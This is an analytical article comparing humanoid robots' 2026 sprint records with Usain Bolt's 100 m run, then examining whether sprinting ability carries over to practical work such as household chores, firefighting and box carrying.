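The false-start rule in athletics doesn't work for robots that start on an operator's command. Officials treat a reaction of less than a tenth of a second as a false start, because nobody can hear the gun and respond that quickly. But if a robot takes 0.4 seconds to respond to a command, its operator could send the command 0.2 seconds before the gun and the robot would still move 0.2 seconds after it. There is no sign that any team did this, but a referee watching only the robots couldn't have detected it.

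Iain Hunter, an exercise scientist at Brigham Young University, told AsiaOne that Bolt would have reached five metres almost two seconds before Tiangong Ultra. That gap seems a little too large. Bolt covered the first 10 metres in 1.89 seconds, according to the official figures in *A Kinematics Analysis Of Three Best 100 M Performances Ever* (Maćkała and Mero, 2013), so he probably passed five metres at about 1.3 seconds. If the robot got there almost two seconds later, at 3.2 seconds in its 9.39-second run, it had to average about 15.3 metres per second over the remaining 95 metres. Its top speed was about 17 metres per second, so it would have needed to accelerate very sharply right after a slow start.

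Even a gap of one second would be huge in a human race. Bolt won the Berlin final by 0.13 seconds.

### How much of the improvement was the start

Guo's estimate of how much the start improved makes it possible to separate the starting delay from the running itself. The table assumes that the robot waited 0.95 seconds in the heat and half a second less in the semifinal.

| Run | Official time | Delay before moving | Time spent running | Average speed while running |
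|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, 2009 | 9.58 s | 0.146 s | 9.43 s | 10.6 m/s |
| Tiangong Ultra, heat | 9.39 s | About 0.95 s | About 8.44 s | 11.8 m/s |
| Tiangong Ultra, semifinal | 8.86 s | About 0.45 s | About 8.41 s | 11.9 m/s |
| Tiangong Ultra, final | 8.64 s | 0.45 s or less | 8.19 s or more | 12.2 m/s or less |

The robot already had most of its advantage on the opening day. In the heat, it covered the distance about a second faster than Bolt once it was moving, but because of a bad start it beat his official time by only 0.19 seconds. Between the heat and the semifinal, its official time fell by 0.53 seconds, while its running time fell by only about 0.03 seconds.

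The robot's time in the final is harder to divide into reaction and running. Baptista reports that the robot reacted faster again, so not all of the last 0.22-second improvement came from faster running.

These figures are rough. If Guo's estimate is off by a tenth of a second, the 0.03 becomes a gain of 0.13 or a loss of 0.07. One team ran the 9.39 and another won the final, so the running program changed between races, and perhaps the robot did too. The model's best time in the heats was 9.32 seconds, not 9.39, and even that run included a mistake at the start, according to 新京报. The improvement from 9.32 to 8.86 is only 0.46 seconds, and a better start could account for all of it.

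The robot set three records in five days, but the largest drop in its time probably came from repairing a fault that no human sprinter has, rather than from running faster.

### Shorter steps, and more of them

Bolt took 41 steps. A Reuters review of the race video, which AsiaOne carried, found that Tiangong Ultra appeared to take more than 50 in its 9.39-second run. The robot stood still for a tenth of that time, so it took about six steps per second over the 8.44 seconds it was running.

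| Runner | Height | Steps | Average step | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, 2009 | 1.96 m | 41 | 2.44 m | About 4.3 |
| Other Berlin finalists, average | 1.77 m | 44.9 | 2.23 m | About 4.5 |
| Tiangong Ultra, heat | 1.8 m | More than 50 | Less than 2 m | About 6 |

Height explains part of the difference in step length. If Bolt were 1.8 metres tall and took steps in the same proportion to his height, they would average 2.24 metres. The other finalists, who were about that tall, took steps of almost exactly that length. The robot's steps are still short for its height, but its cadence is much more unusual.

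Maćkała and Mero cite earlier research which found that every sprinter at top speed takes about a third of a second to swing a leg, from lifting the foot to putting it down again. Faster sprinters are faster mainly because they push harder on the ground. The robot takes six steps per second, so each of its legs completes a full cycle, including its time on the ground, in about the time a human leg needs for the swing alone.

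Park Hae-won, who leads the humanoid lab at the South Korean university KAIST, told AsiaOne that an electric motor creates rotation and can sit at the joint. A muscle can only pull, so a second muscle has to pull the leg back, and each produces less force the faster it shortens. Motors also lose torque at speed, but engineers can fit a bigger one or change the gears. Han Gang told 新京报 that Tiangong Ultra's joints can produce enough torque for a small electric car. The battery has to deliver power as fast as the joints use it, and Tang Jian told 凤凰网 that his team had chosen one that can release a large current instantly.

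Human legs have their own advantage because tendons and flexible joints absorb some of the energy of each landing and return part of it in the next push. A robot with stiff gears has to supply more of the energy for each push from its battery.

Parunchaya Jamkrajang thought that short steps also help a robot to balance and that it would fall if its stride became too wide. Park Suhan, a robotics professor at Kwangwoon University, had a compatible explanation, that the gait reflected what the motors do best rather than an attempt to copy human sprinters.

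The robots' lead over Bolt in top speed is bigger than their times suggest. Štuhec, Planjšek and colleagues (2023), in *Multicomponent Velocity Measurement for Linear Sprinting*, reanalysed laser measurements of the Berlin race and found that Bolt peaked at 12.32 metres per second. At that speed, 100 metres takes 8.12 seconds, so reacting and accelerating added 1.46 seconds to his time. By the same calculation, Honor's Lightning lost 2.42 seconds in its 9.32-second test, where it peaked at 14.5 metres per second. If Tiangong Ultra reached its stated top speed of 17 metres per second in the final, it lost about 2.76 seconds.

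Bolt accelerated far better than the robots, but they beat his time because their top speeds were 18 to 38 per cent higher than his.

### Fatigue explains very little of the gap

Even world-class sprinters begin to slow in the last 20 metres, Matt Bundle told AsiaOne, while Tiangong Ultra held its top speed to the end of its 9.39-second run. This is a real difference between muscles and motors, but it may not be why the robot won.

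Bolt hardly slowed, though. His official time from 60 to 70 metres was 0.81 seconds, and he ran the next three 10-metre stretches in 0.82, 0.83 and 0.83. If he had kept up his best pace to the finish, he would have saved 0.05 seconds and run 9.53. Štuhec and colleagues saw no noticeable slowing in his last 10 metres. Fatigue therefore accounts for about a twentieth of the 0.94-second gap.

Human fatigue affects the comparison much more in longer races. Tiangong Ultra's average speed was 11 per cent higher than the human record in the 100 metres, 13 per cent higher in the 400 and 45 per cent higher in the 1,500. The last two figures use the human records given by 新京报, 43.03 seconds for the 400 and 3 minutes 26 seconds for the 1,500. The robot ran these two races at almost the same average speed. A person can't keep up their 400-metre racing pace for 1,500 metres, because muscles soon use up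 their fastest source of energy and then have to work at a lower power.

Heat and battery charge limit robots instead, but neither need matter in so short a sprint, at least for a robot built for it.

### Legs made to order

The Next Web called the 10 centimetres that Honor added to Lightning's 95-centimetre legs "a design change aimed at one number".

If Lightning swings its legs through the same angle at the same cadence, making them 10.5 per cent longer increases its step length, and therefore its speed, by 10.5 per cent. Swinging the same weight at the end of the longer leg takes about 22 per cent more torque (1.105 squared), and the leg's extra material adds a little to that. Honor could supply the extra torque with stronger motors.

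Bolt also benefited from long legs. Maćkała and Mero list his height and leg length among the reasons he beat the other finalists, whose steps were about 20 centimetres shorter. But Bolt had to race with his own body, and the rules strictly limit what a runner can add to it. World Athletics allows soles up to 20 millimetres thick on the track, as Carveth notes, so Honor's change was five times the thickest legal sole. In 2025 the American runner Rajpaul Pannu finished first in a national 100-mile championship but lost the title because his shoes measured 48 millimetres at the heel, 8 over the limit for road races.

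The Games separated robots by height, but within each class makers could change a robot's proportions between races, which athletes cannot do with their own bodies.

### Different rules, in both directions

It would be wrong to assume that the conditions in Beijing simply favoured the robot.

| Condition | Bolt, Berlin 2009 | Tiangong Ultra, Beijing 2026 | Which runner it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
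| Starting position | Crouched, in blocks | Standing, without blocks | Bolt |
| Response to the gun | His own | An operator's, then the robot's | Bolt |
| Wind | Tailwind of 0.9 m/s | Indoors | Bolt |
| Lane | 1.22 m wide, rivals on both sides | 2.1 m wide, with buffer lanes | The robot |
| Staying in lane | By eye | Sensor and a map made beforehand | The robot |
| Body | Natural, with limits on shoes | Engineers can redesign it | The robot |
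| Timing | Automatic, with a photo finish | Method unpublished | Unclear |

Hunter expects robots would get "a lot faster" with starting blocks, which give a sprinter something solid to push back against at the start. Bolt's tailwind made a smaller difference, about 0.05 seconds by the usual rule of thumb, though *The force, power and energy of the 100 meter sprint* (2009) argues that it "cannot be neglected". The tailwind was well within the limit of 2 metres per second for records, but in still air the robot's lead would probably have been nearer one second.

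World Athletics refused to recognise Jacob Kiplimo's 2025 half marathon time of 56 minutes and 42 seconds as a record because a pace vehicle had sheltered him from the wind, as Carveth reports. No outside body checks robot records in this way.

The organisers did guard against teams secretly steering their robots, a kind of cheating that athletics doesn't have to worry about. To rule it out, a competition staff member asked a 新京报 reporter beside the track whether the hotspot on the reporter's equipment was on. The state broadcaster CCTV said the organisers also had an electronic system to assist referees, but didn't say whether the system timed the races.

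Han told 新京报 that robots at these Games carried a ranging sensor on their heads and used a three-dimensional map of the arena, which their teams had made before racing. With these, the robots could track their position to within centimetres and no longer had to follow the painted lines, although the Tokyo team's G1 still did. Brooks's complaint that the half-marathon robots ran on a mapped course also applies to the sprint by X-Humanoid's Tiangong Ultra. The map probably saved little time on a straight track, where Bolt hardly had to look for his lane either, but it spared the robot from having to find its way, as a runner in an unfamiliar place must.

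### Horses, cars and legs

Brooks compared the April half marathon to horses racing cars, and in one way the analogy suits the sprint too. A car that beats a horse has a different source of power, and its win doesn't show that it can do the other things a horse can. It can't jump a fence or pick its way down a rocky path. Tiangong Ultra also has more in common with a car than its shape suggests. Jin Yongbin of JingShi Technology, which helped to develop the robot named Bolt, told CCTV that the motors, batteries, drives and transmissions in humanoids are a perfect fit for the car industry's supply chain.

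But a car keeps its wheels on the ground and doesn't have to balance. A running robot has at most one foot on the ground, and for part of every step it has none. About six times a second, it has to land in a position from which it can push off again, and it falls if it gets this badly wrong. Bolt had to solve the same problem, so a legged robot is a fairer opponent for him than a car. The robot's result is also more informative about the limits of running. Tiangong Ultra's time shows that two legs can go much faster than 12 metres per second, so the limit Bolt reached comes from the human body rather than from running on two legs.

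Some makers have tried to make their robots even more like human sprinters. CCTV described the robot Bolt as over 1.8 metres tall and more than 80 kilograms, about the size of a grown man. Its designers modelled its ankles and arches on the way human feet and tendons store energy, and had it practise the movements of Olympic champions in simulation. A race between this robot and a sprinter would be a better test of running technique, though the robot would still use motors.

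The robot's name is based on a careless comparison. Its makers chose it because the robot had reached a peak of more than 11 metres per second in the laboratory, which beat Usain Bolt's average of 10.44 in Berlin, but Bolt's own peak was 12.32.

In another way, Brooks's analogy is too generous to the robots. Horses and cars competed for the same work, and speed on the road mattered a lot in that work, so winning a race showed that a car had something buyers wanted. Hardly anyone pays people to sprint except in sport, where the interest is in what a human body can do.

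The comparison with Bolt is sound only as a claim about speed, because a two-legged machine has covered 100 flat metres faster than any person on record. It doesn't show that the machine moves about better or is a better athlete. Bolt got away from the start far more quickly, with a body that nobody could redesign for the race. A fair test of athletic ability would have to include starting, turning, stopping and rough ground, all with the same body and no map.

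## Whether fast running leads to useful work

Almost nobody needs a robot that sprints, so the record matters for work only if what made it possible also helps robots do other jobs. Roberts, the Queensland robotics professor, suggested loading and unloading a dishwasher as a more modest test. He wrote just after the Games that "sending people to the Moon is more straightforward" than building a humanoid that can do this reliably.

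### What a dishwasher demands

A robot at a dishwasher first has to see the plates, teaspoons and pans, in lighting that can cause problems for a camera but not for a person. It then has to choose where to grip each item and how hard, work out where the item goes, and plan the next move. Roberts thinks the hardest part is responding when something goes wrong. If a plate slips, the robot has to notice and decide what to do.

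| What a dishwasher demands | Does a sprint exercise it? |
|---|---|
| Seeing and identifying objects | Hardly: the robot only has to find its position on a track |
| Choosing a grip and a force | No: its hands are empty |
| Planning a sequence of actions | No: its makers fixed the plan before the race |
| Noticing a failure | Only a loss of balance or a drift across the lane |
| Recovering from a failure | Only by adjusting the next few steps |
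| Keeping its balance | Yes, far more than a dishwasher does |

The sprint is hardest on balance, which matters so little at a dishwasher that a robot on wheels could do the job.

The number of actions makes the chore harder still. Suppose the dishwasher holds 30 items, and each needs one grasp and one placement. A robot that gets each of the 60 actions right 99 per cent of the time will load the machine without a mistake only 55 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 60). If it gets each action right 99.9 per cent of the time, that rises to 94 per cent. The robot can achieve this improvement by making a tenth as many mistakes or by noticing and repairing nine out of ten of them, so Roberts is right to emphasise recovery.

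A sprint is also a long chain of actions. Tiangong Ultra takes more than 50 steps and stays upright because each step corrects the errors of the one before. But those errors are similar, and the robot can nearly always correct them by pushing off differently or placing its next foot better. A robot loading a dishwasher would need different ways to deal with a slipping plate, a jammed rack and a fork on the floor.

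### How robots did at practical tasks

The Games' practical events tested usefulness more directly than the track races did. The organisers increased the number of these events from 6 to 21, according to Beijing Youth Daily, and held several in working buildings. Teams could control their robots remotely, but officials halved the scores of those that did.

雷峰网's *横扫最难赛场，复核满分，银河通用无遥操出战100%夺冠* gives the fullest account of the household, restaurant and supermarket events. It is a trade-press article and very favourable to Galbot, which won all three. People's Daily Online's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) covers the assembly contest. The Yangtse Evening Post interviewed technicians from AgiBot, which won the library and firefighting events.

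| Event | Task | Winner | How the winner worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Tidy up, fold clothes, wash and hang laundry, within 30 minutes | Galbot | Autonomously |
| Restaurant | Heat food and deliver a drink | Galbot, in 6 min 55 s | Autonomously |
| Supermarket | Pick orders, restock shelves and return misplaced goods, within 20 minutes | Galbot, which took all three medals | Autonomously |
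| Library | Collect and shelve books and correct misplaced ones, within 30 minutes | AgiBot | Autonomously, with a map made beforehand |
| Firefighting | Identify hazards, shut valves and put out a fire, within 30 minutes | AgiBot | By remote control |
| Power-tool assembly | Drive screws for five minutes | LinkerBot, with 18 screws | Autonomously |

The household event was the longest of Galbot's three. *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026) reports that tidying the living room was worth 75 points, folding clothes 100, and washing and hanging laundry 125. Partway through, a voice told the robot that a parcel had arrived. The robot had to stop, bring the parcel inside and then resume its chore. This interruption tests planning and recovery, which are both on Roberts's list.

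Galbot's robot did all of this by itself and folded trousers as well as tops, according to 北青网, whose article reads like a company press release. To guard against cheating, officials later gave teams up to five attempts to repeat their skills, and Galbot got full marks on its first. 北青网 gives the winning score as 305, which is impossible on Tao's 300-point scale unless there were bonus points, and it counts 16 teams, while Tao counts 38.

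雷峰网 observed that most teams in these events chose remote control, although it halved their points. One competitor explained that this was better than having the robot freeze or smash up the kitchen. With that penalty, any robot that could perform more than half as well on its own as under remote control would have scored higher working alone. So unless they were mainly afraid of damage, most teams expected their robots to perform no more than half as well on their own.

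Having a human operator doesn't guarantee that a robot can complete a practical task. Only three of the 12 teams that attempted the firefighting event on 16 August finished it, Sun (2026) reported in *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG*. At least some teams had human help, with members wearing virtual-reality headsets to adjust their robots remotely before their runs. The event took place at a real fire brigade, where rain and changing light made it harder for robots to recognise things. A Tiangong team's robot completed one of the three tasks.

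AgiBot won with such a remote-control system and a metal attachment on the robot's wrist. The fire extinguisher weighed up to 5 kilograms, more than most humanoid grippers can hold, so the team designed the attachment to hook the extinguisher and drop it into a tilted holder on the robot's base.

This lends some support to Guo's view that the body has to come first, but the weak part of the body here was the hand, which faster running does not improve. The same weakness appeared in weightlifting. A joint team from X-Humanoid and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the class for robots of 40 to 80 kilograms by lifting just 16 kilograms. Wen Han, an engineer on the team, told 新京报 that the hand was the "most fragile link" under load. The team had changed the robot's training to stop the arm from straining the hand.

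X-Humanoid makes the world's fastest running humanoid, but Tao reports that it entered a wheeled robot, Tianyi 2.0, in the practical events. Tianyi 2.0 has a torso that moves up and down to reach different heights. The company preferred wheels for chores on flat floors, although its legged robot, Tiangong Ultra, did win the five-part event, in which it ran, carried and grasped things.

The hotel event is harder to judge because the accounts describe the tasks but not the scores. Robots had to load two suitcases and two bags onto a trolley, push it to a room, unload it, put out a towel, slippers and water, and then make the bed. A competitor told The Beijing News (新京报) that the hotel's narrow corridors made the luggage difficult to handle, and that a real building was very different from a mock-up.

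### Is folding laundry harder than sprinting?

Ding and Liu both said that folding clothes is harder for a robot than running or doing a backflip. That claim needs some qualification, because by the end of August 2026 a robot had folded clothes in a competition without help. So does Roberts's remark that making tea in a person's own kitchen is "science fiction" for a robot, because Galbot's restaurant robot had just used tongs, turned a microwave dial and delivered a drink, though not in someone's home.

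Cloth is hard for robots to handle. 雷峰网 points out that six numbers can describe a cup's position and orientation, so a robot can calculate how to pick it up, but a crumpled shirt has no such short description.

But the teams could prepare for this. A week before the Games, CCTV visited practice mock-ups of the competition rooms, built inside the skating oval. One team had put cameras on its robot's head and hands and was repeatedly recording its attempts as training data for the model that controlled it. This is much like training a running policy on the conditions of a particular race.

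Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) that with enough data, a robot's success rate at a task can come close to 100 per cent in a controlled setting, but can then fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change. He was speaking of manipulation in general and gave no figures for laundry.

A medal is weak evidence of how often a robot succeeds. Galbot had one very good run in the household event and one in the check afterwards. A robot that succeeds only 22 per cent of the time would still succeed twice in a row about one time in 20.

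The sceptics are comparing an easy kind of running with a hard kind of laundry. Robots have now sprinted down a mapped lane and folded prepared garments in a rehearsed room, which are similar tests. Folding whatever is in the basket in a stranger's home is more like Fern's test of crossing an unfamiliar crowded market. Wang's remark suggests that robots can't yet do this kind of laundry reliably, and the sprint gives no reason to think they could cross the market either. Most of the difference in difficulty comes from the variety a robot has to handle, not from the chore itself.

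Robots are still better at easy kinds of running than at easy kinds of housework. The fastest robot sprinter beat the human record, while the household robots only had to finish their tasks within half an hour. LinkerBot's winning robot took about 17 seconds per screw, and a person with the same tool would probably be faster.

### Where the robots go

Sales figures give a rough idea of what buyers think humanoids can do. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter* (2026), from the car-industry news site Gasgoo, breaks these down by use. The numbers of robots below are the shares multiplied by 22,000.

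| Use | Share of shipments | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | About 7,400 |
| Data production and research | 27% | About 5,900 |
| Service and guidance | About 19% | About 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | About 2,800 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% | About 1,100 |

Factories and warehouses together received fewer than one in five of the robots shipped. That is still nearly 4,000 machines in six months, but some may be in trials rather than doing regular work, and the figures don't include how many hours the robots work or how often a person has to intervene.

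Unitree's experience suggests that many humanoid robots don't work very well yet. The company began placing robots on car production lines in 2024, and Wang says they are still limited to simple assembly. They are less efficient than human workers and need retraining for each new task, so Unitree has not greatly expanded their use. Wang has a strong commercial reason to say the opposite, which makes this some of the best evidence available.

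X-Humanoid's own factory work is also at an early stage. Baptista reports that Tianyi 2.0 has lifted boxes of 8 to 12 kilograms onto shelves at the Foton Cummins engine factory in Beijing, which described the work as exploratory. The company has not disclosed how many robots it has sold or put to work. Tianyi moves on wheels, so even complete success at the factory would provide little evidence about the value of running.

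Galbot makes the largest claims about long-running use. According to 雷峰网, its robots have served customers for over a year at about 200 retail sites in nearly 50 Chinese cities. The company and its partners have also set up almost 100 automated pharmacies, the first of which opened in September 2024 and has operated day and night for nearly two years. The total of more than a million items dispensed seems more likely to cover several pharmacies than the first alone, which would have had to dispense an item roughly every minute.

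Handling a million items is much better evidence of usefulness than winning a gold medal, though an error rate and a count of human interventions would make it stronger. However, the robot meets far less variety in a pharmacy of under 50 square metres, where every box has its shelf, than it would in a home.

In a smaller example from November, seven AlphaBot robots from the Shenzhen company Ai² Robotics served drinks to journalists at the APEC summit for seven days in a row, according to Xinhua's *Tech innovator advances embodied intelligence with productivity-oriented robots* (2026). Xinhua called them reliable but didn't say how many drinks they served or how much help they needed.

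These deployments fit Fern's view quite well. He told Zhuang that humanoids weren't ready for messy environments, but made an exception for entertainment and "a limited number of tightly constrained industrial settings". If Galbot's account is right, shops and pharmacies are now exceptions too.

Investors are putting money into the robots' software. Chinese companies working on AI for robots raised 93.5 billion yuan (about 14.1 billion US dollars) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026). Gao Yang, co-founder of Spirit AI, told Reuters that the brain is "the weakest link in the complete robotics stack". Gao has a commercial interest in this view because his company works on robot intelligence, but Wang Xingxing, who makes robots, agrees with him.

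### Does running help with climbing and carrying?

Guo argues that running carries over to useful work because it develops general mobility. He cites Omni, X-Humanoid's smaller robot, which climbed from the first floor of the company's headquarters to the 17th. If each floor has about 20 steps, Omni climbed about 320, which takes reasonable endurance and good foot placement.

It is much less clear that sprinting had anything to do with Omni's ability to climb stairs. On stairs, the robot moves slowly and has to place each foot in relation to a fixed edge, while on a flat track it can put its feet almost anywhere in the lane. X-Humanoid tunes its software separately even for different distances on the same track, so it probably trained or tuned a separate policy for stairs. A fair test would compare Omni with a similar robot that had never trained to sprint.

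Omni's races are more informative because they took place in public. 新京报 reported that it won the small-class 400 metres in 45.66 seconds, including a penalty. The next day its team won the 400-metre obstacle race in 4 minutes and 11.44 seconds, according to *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026). The obstacle race took five and a half times as long, at an average of 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, even though the rules didn't require autonomy.

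This result can support either side. X-Humanoid's teams came first and third, so the company with the fastest runners was also good at obstacles. But Omni kept very little of its speed. Guo told Zhang and Chen that the biggest challenge was controlling the whole body in response to the surroundings, which a flat race hardly requires. The team used human motion data to train its robots for this, and also taught them to get up after a fall.

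Some accounts attribute the time of 4 minutes and 11.44 seconds to the 4 × 100-metre relay, which seems to be a mistake. Beijing Youth Daily gives the winning time for the relay, held the day after the obstacle race, as 2 minutes and 20.79 seconds. It also explains that there was no physical baton and the robots only had to overlap within a 30-metre zone, so the relay tested coordination but not object handling.

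X-Humanoid's work on carrying boxes is closer to a real job. *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks*, which the company's engineers wrote with colleagues at Huazhong University, dates from March 2026, five months before the record. In the system it describes, a trained policy controls the 12 leg joints, while a separate program finds the box with a camera and calculates how the arms should move.

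A box changes the robot's balance whenever the arms move it, so the leg policy receives the positions of the arm joints, although it doesn't control them. A second network uses recent sensor readings to estimate the robot's speed, the height of its body and the disturbance from the load. In training, the engineers moved the simulated arms at random and gradually made the movements stronger, because strong disturbances at the start made the learning unstable.

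Like sprint training, this uses simulated practice, rewards and randomised physics, but the engineers rewarded different things. The largest reward weight, 2.0, was for keeping the body at the commanded height, which matters when a robot squats to pick up a box. Matching the commanded speed had a weight of 1.2. A sprinting robot can also swing its arms to balance its legs, whereas carrying a box makes the arms a hindrance to balance.

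The paper describes no running policy as a starting point, so the robot did not learn to carry boxes by first learning to sprint. The two projects do share people. Two of the paper's co-authors, Tang Jian and Xu Zhiyuan, have explained X-Humanoid's running methods to the press. Engineers surely learn things from racing that they can use elsewhere, but they could presumably learn at least as much about carrying boxes by working on that directly.

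The hardware argument has a similar problem, because extra torque is probably not the main thing a box-carrying robot lacks. Han Gang told People's Daily Online that X-Humanoid used joints with 300 newton-metres of torque in 2025, and that stronger ones have since become common in the industry. Holding a 12-kilogram box half a metre in front of a joint takes about 59 newton-metres, a fifth of what the older joints could deliver, though the robot also has to support its own arms and torso.

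Wang Haihua, X-Humanoid's deputy general manager, claims that technology from the competition goes directly into practical work. The examples Wang gave Beijing Youth Daily were sorting goods and calibrating infrared thermometers, a process that a robot had made more than six times as efficient. Both use Huisi Kaiwu, the software platform that X-Humanoid's robots share, so improvements made for one robot could well reach another. But calibrating a thermometer involves no running, and Wang didn't identify anything in it that came from the competition.

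The practical events may contribute more directly to useful work. People's Daily Online reported that at the closing ceremony the organisers released more than 2,500 hours of data several institutions collected in training and competition. He Wang of Galbot told Science and Technology Daily that collecting data at a reasonable cost is still a bottleneck when robots work in unfamiliar settings. Shared recordings of robots handling real objects should help with that more than a faster sprint would.

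### From a demonstration to wide use

Milford's comparison with self-driving cars gives some idea of how long the next stage could take. Decades passed between early cross-continent highway trips and safe, widespread use. Most of the work in between went into handling rare events, which a single successful trip almost never includes.

The analogy overstates how close the sprint is to useful work. The car on the highway was already doing the job people wanted done, just not reliably enough, whereas a sprinting robot isn't doing a useful job. Galbot's half hour in the apartment is a better counterpart to the highway trip, so if Milford's timeline applies, it starts with that half hour.

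Humanoid robots could improve faster than self-driving cars did. A robot that drops a plate does far less harm than a car that hits somebody, and factories can fence off their robots until they improve. The humanoid industry also has much more money than the early self-driving projects had. But a household robot has to master many more tasks than a self-driving car does.

A half-hour event is too short to show that a robot is dependable enough for household use. Suppose a robot handles 100 objects a day and its owners will tolerate one breakage a month. That allows about one breakage in every 3,000 actions. To be 95 per cent confident that the robot meets this standard, a tester would need to see roughly 9,000 actions in a row without a breakage, which is three months of normal use.

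Nobody seems to have published the comparisons needed to show that sprinting helps a robot do useful work. The most direct comparison would use two identical robots. Engineers would train one to sprint and then to carry boxes over rough ground, and spend the same computing time training the other only to carry boxes. If the first robot fell less often or learned the task faster, the sprint training would have helped.

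To test the hardware, X-Humanoid could fit the 2025 joints and then the 2026 joints to the same robot, and measure how long it works in a factory with each set before something breaks. If the joints built for racing lasted longer under ordinary loads, that would strongly support Guo's argument. This test would take months. Comparing the policies could be much quicker, since the Noetix team needed only about 15 hours to train its sprinter.
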